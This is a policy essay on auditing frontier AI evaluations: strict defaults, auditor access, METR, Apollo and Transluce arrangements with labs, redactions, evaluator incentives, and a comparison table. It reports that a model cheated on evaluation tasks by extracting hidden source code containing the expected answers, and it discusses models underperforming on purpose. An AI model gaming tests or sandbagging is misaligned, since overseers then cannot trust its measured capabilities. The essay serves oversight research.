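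The strict default gives developers clearly better incentives, and the Basel Committee made a similar choice when it counted a missing loss figure as an exception. Its main cost falls on small developers. A firm whose harmless model would earn only $2 million can't afford $3 million of tests, so it would drop the model, while a large company could easily pay. Applying the strict default only to models that pass a size filter removes most of this problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 models a year, this would cut the total cost of testing from $3 billion to $120 million, because only 40 models pass the filter. The regulator could pay for the tests of any small firm left among the 40.

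Delays that developers didn't cause would also prolong the duty. If no qualified evaluator is free for three months, the model stays under the duty for that time.

The strict default fails if the regulator accepts poor tests. Suppose a shallow test costs $500,000 and always makes the model look safe and well understood. If being caught only means that the duty applies after all, the regulator has to catch more than 42.5% of shallow tests to make them unprofitable. Adding a $65 million fine lowers that to just over 10%. A fine that large would be fair for concealment but not for an honest mistake, and the regulator can't tell the two apart without good records.

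### What an auditor would need

An auditor has to know exactly which model the developer tested. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can prove that the released model is the same one. The developer should also record the filters and standing instructions around the model, since these change its behaviour without changing the weights.

Testing earlier versions of a model matters as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Supplying early versions is practical. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model.

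The auditor also needs the full logs, because a list of passes and failures can hide a decision that changes the result, such as how to count cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

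A low score also means little unless the auditor knows how much staff time and computing, and how many attempts, went into eliciting it. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Unpublished results are harder to obtain. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a model. A developer that runs five independent tests and reports only the best result has a 67% chance of wrongly clearing the model. The auditor therefore needs a list of every run, including abandoned ones. A dishonest developer could leave some out, but because tests use computing power, the auditor could compare the list with the developer's computing records and ask about any large discrepancy.

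Finally, the auditor should repeat a sample of the tests on private tasks, in case the developer trained the model on the original questions. Suppose a developer reports a 20% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks. The auditor gives the model 50 new tasks of equal difficulty and investigates if it completes 16 or more. If the reported rate were accurate, the auditor would investigate about 3% of the time. If the true rate were 40%, the auditor would investigate 90% of the time. At a true rate of 30%, that falls to 43%, so a test of this size would often miss a modest understatement.

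### What outside evaluators get today

METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic comes closest so far to such an audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

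The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR worked under the same rules when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report.

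Readers can still check part of this by calculating a speed-up from Anthropic's public models. Those models give an estimate of about 1.7, which agrees in direction with METR's. Readers can also see that the result depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. But outsiders cannot check the scores of unreleased models or the guess of 80%, which presumably rests largely on interviews and internal records. For those, readers can at least use the table of redactions to see what they are taking on trust.

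METR had weaker rights when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the evaluation. METR informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

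Tests can't reveal some facts about a model. In 2025, as part of METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased the group's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. How thorough the checklist was is hard to judge, because METR left its specific wording out of the published report. Sato, a METR employee, listed this among the redactions and wrote that none of them had affected the conclusions. A checklist takes little effort and can cover matters that only the developer knows, but it depends on the developer's honesty. Lawmakers could strengthen it by penalizing false answers.

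Since October, evaluators have begun working inside the companies for longer periods. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace, and kept the authority to require redactions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

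In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit Transluce says its staff will get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

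Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months studying models throughout training, evaluation and internal use. By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work, possibly so far that Apollo could reach no definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI now took the full scope to be "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The dispute might have stayed private if the agreement hadn't given Apollo the right to explain the limits on its work publicly.

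### Why access isn't enough

Now that leading companies have promised outsiders access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful. An evaluator can see everything a company has and still find that the company never ran the right experiment. In the spring, for instance, METR had access to Anthropic's staff survey and judged it inadequate. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. A model's ability to spot errors added to published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone whose own experiment has failed, and more access to that test would not settle whether it can. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

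Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that shared safety standards for the risk of people losing control of AI can't rest on judgements outsiders can't examine. Companies' current claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so Cotra wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors would learn from this evidence, since they find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately. Independent scientists, who stand to gain less from fast progress, could help set the standards. Publication would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly with the companies.

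Unexplained judgements would be especially problematic under an uncertainty trigger, because it turns an evaluator's doubt into a legal duty. In the earlier example, evaluators gave the middling model's estimate a standard deviation of 15, which put its probability of being past the danger line at 9% and brought it under the duty. With a standard deviation of 10, the probability would have been 2.3% and the duty would not have applied. A developer can't contest that choice, and a court can't review it, unless the evaluator explains how they chose the number.

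Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more structured approach, in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra objects that the claims aren't yet good enough to audit. That objection is weaker here, because a regulator could require a claim in a checkable form, such as "the success rate on these tasks is below 5% at 95% confidence". Open-ended investigation would still be needed for dangers that no existing test covers.

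### Secrecy and security

Developers can reasonably object that detailed reports could reveal commercial secrets. A report that explained how Anthropic doubled its pace might help others do the same, which would be bad for Anthropic and possibly for safety. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff rule out perfect transparency. Cotra considers METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face fairly transparent, even though METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code.

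But developers have a much stronger case for keeping their research speed secret than for withholding most measures of uncertainty. To check an upper confidence bound, a reader needs the number of tasks, attempts and successes, none of which reveals how the developer trained the model. The tasks may have to stay private, because developers could train on them and some would be hazardous to publish. A regulator could see the tasks and the unredacted report, while the public saw the counts and a list of what was omitted. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce works somewhat like this, except that the full report goes to a body within the OpenAI Foundation rather than a regulator.

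Giving evaluators deep access also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment. But the developer may then be able to watch the audit, so evaluators should write their private tasks elsewhere and bring them in only for the test.

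### The evaluators' own interests

Most auditors depend on outside money. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. METR does accept tokens, which give it free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars, but does not suggest that METR would resell them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. There is no evidence that this money has changed a finding, but a regulator choosing auditors would still have to consider the funding.

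Evaluators may depend on developers more for access than for money. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with developers. The other three cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Every listed report on a closed model therefore depended on the developer's cooperation. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, which donor funding cannot do.

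Declaring uncertainty can also bring an evaluator more work. A commercial evaluator has a reason to stay unsure if a finding of "not yet clear" leads to another paid round of tests. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to reach a firm conclusion. Alarming results may attract donors even to a non-profit that isn't paid for its evaluations. Cotra works at METR, which would do some of the investigations that Cotra's essay recommends, but publishing the evidence would make METR's mistakes easier to find.

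The regulator could collect a levy from all covered developers, use it to pay evaluators a flat fee whatever they conclude, and give any follow-up tests to a different evaluator. It could also occasionally give evaluators a model with planted abilities and grade their estimates with the interval score from forecasting. This score penalizes wide ranges, so evaluators who exaggerated their uncertainty would do badly.

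These remedies require more evaluators than exist. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers in 2025. METR is also on OpenAI's new list and on Anthropic's. By Gyges's account, it has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations. Forty assessments a year as large as METR's at Anthropic would occupy about 24 people full time. A government could afford to hire that many, but it would have trouble finding 24 skilled people who hadn't recently worked for a developer and didn't hope to soon.

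### How the five measures compare

The ratings below assume the strict default, guaranteed access for auditors, and an outside evaluator that runs the decisive tests. Without those conditions, every rating in the last column would be poor. Prediction error has the best ratings overall, although a single model provides few independent forecasts. The elicitation gap is the hardest measure for developers to distort.

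| Measure | Can it be defined as a number? | Can outsiders audit it? | Can a regulator protect it from gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that cannot rule a capability out | **Good.** The upper confidence bound follows from a formula once the tasks and method are fixed, unless the test is saturated. | **Fair.** Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the tasks have to stay private. | **Fair.** Running fewer tests raises the bound, but a model that holds back on every task lowers it. |
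| Unexplained benchmark jumps | **Fair.** The residual is simple to calculate, but two reasonable trend lines gave opposite answers for Claude Fable 5.2. | **Good.** Epoch AI's index has public code and many public scores, although companies' private indexes do not. | **Poor.** Developers can influence which benchmarks count, and leaked questions distort the scores. |
| Elicitation gaps | **Fair.** Testing establishes only a minimum size for the gap. | **Fair.** An auditor can reproduce an improvement that someone has found, but can't confirm that no larger one exists. | **Good.** When an outsider runs the second test, the developer's best defence is to have tested well. |
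| Evaluator disagreement | **Fair.** The spread of scores is a number, but three evaluators give a very noisy one, and objections to an argument need judgement. | **Fair.** An auditor can check that evaluators reported separately and gave reasons, but can't recalculate their opinions. | **Poor.** With so few qualified bodies, developers can learn which are lenient, and shared methods can produce false agreement. |
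| Prediction error | **Good.** The interval score penalises both wide ranges and misses. | **Good.** Anyone can compare a sealed forecast with the published results. | **Fair.** Randomly chosen tests and early deadlines help, but secret testing beforehand is hard to detect. |
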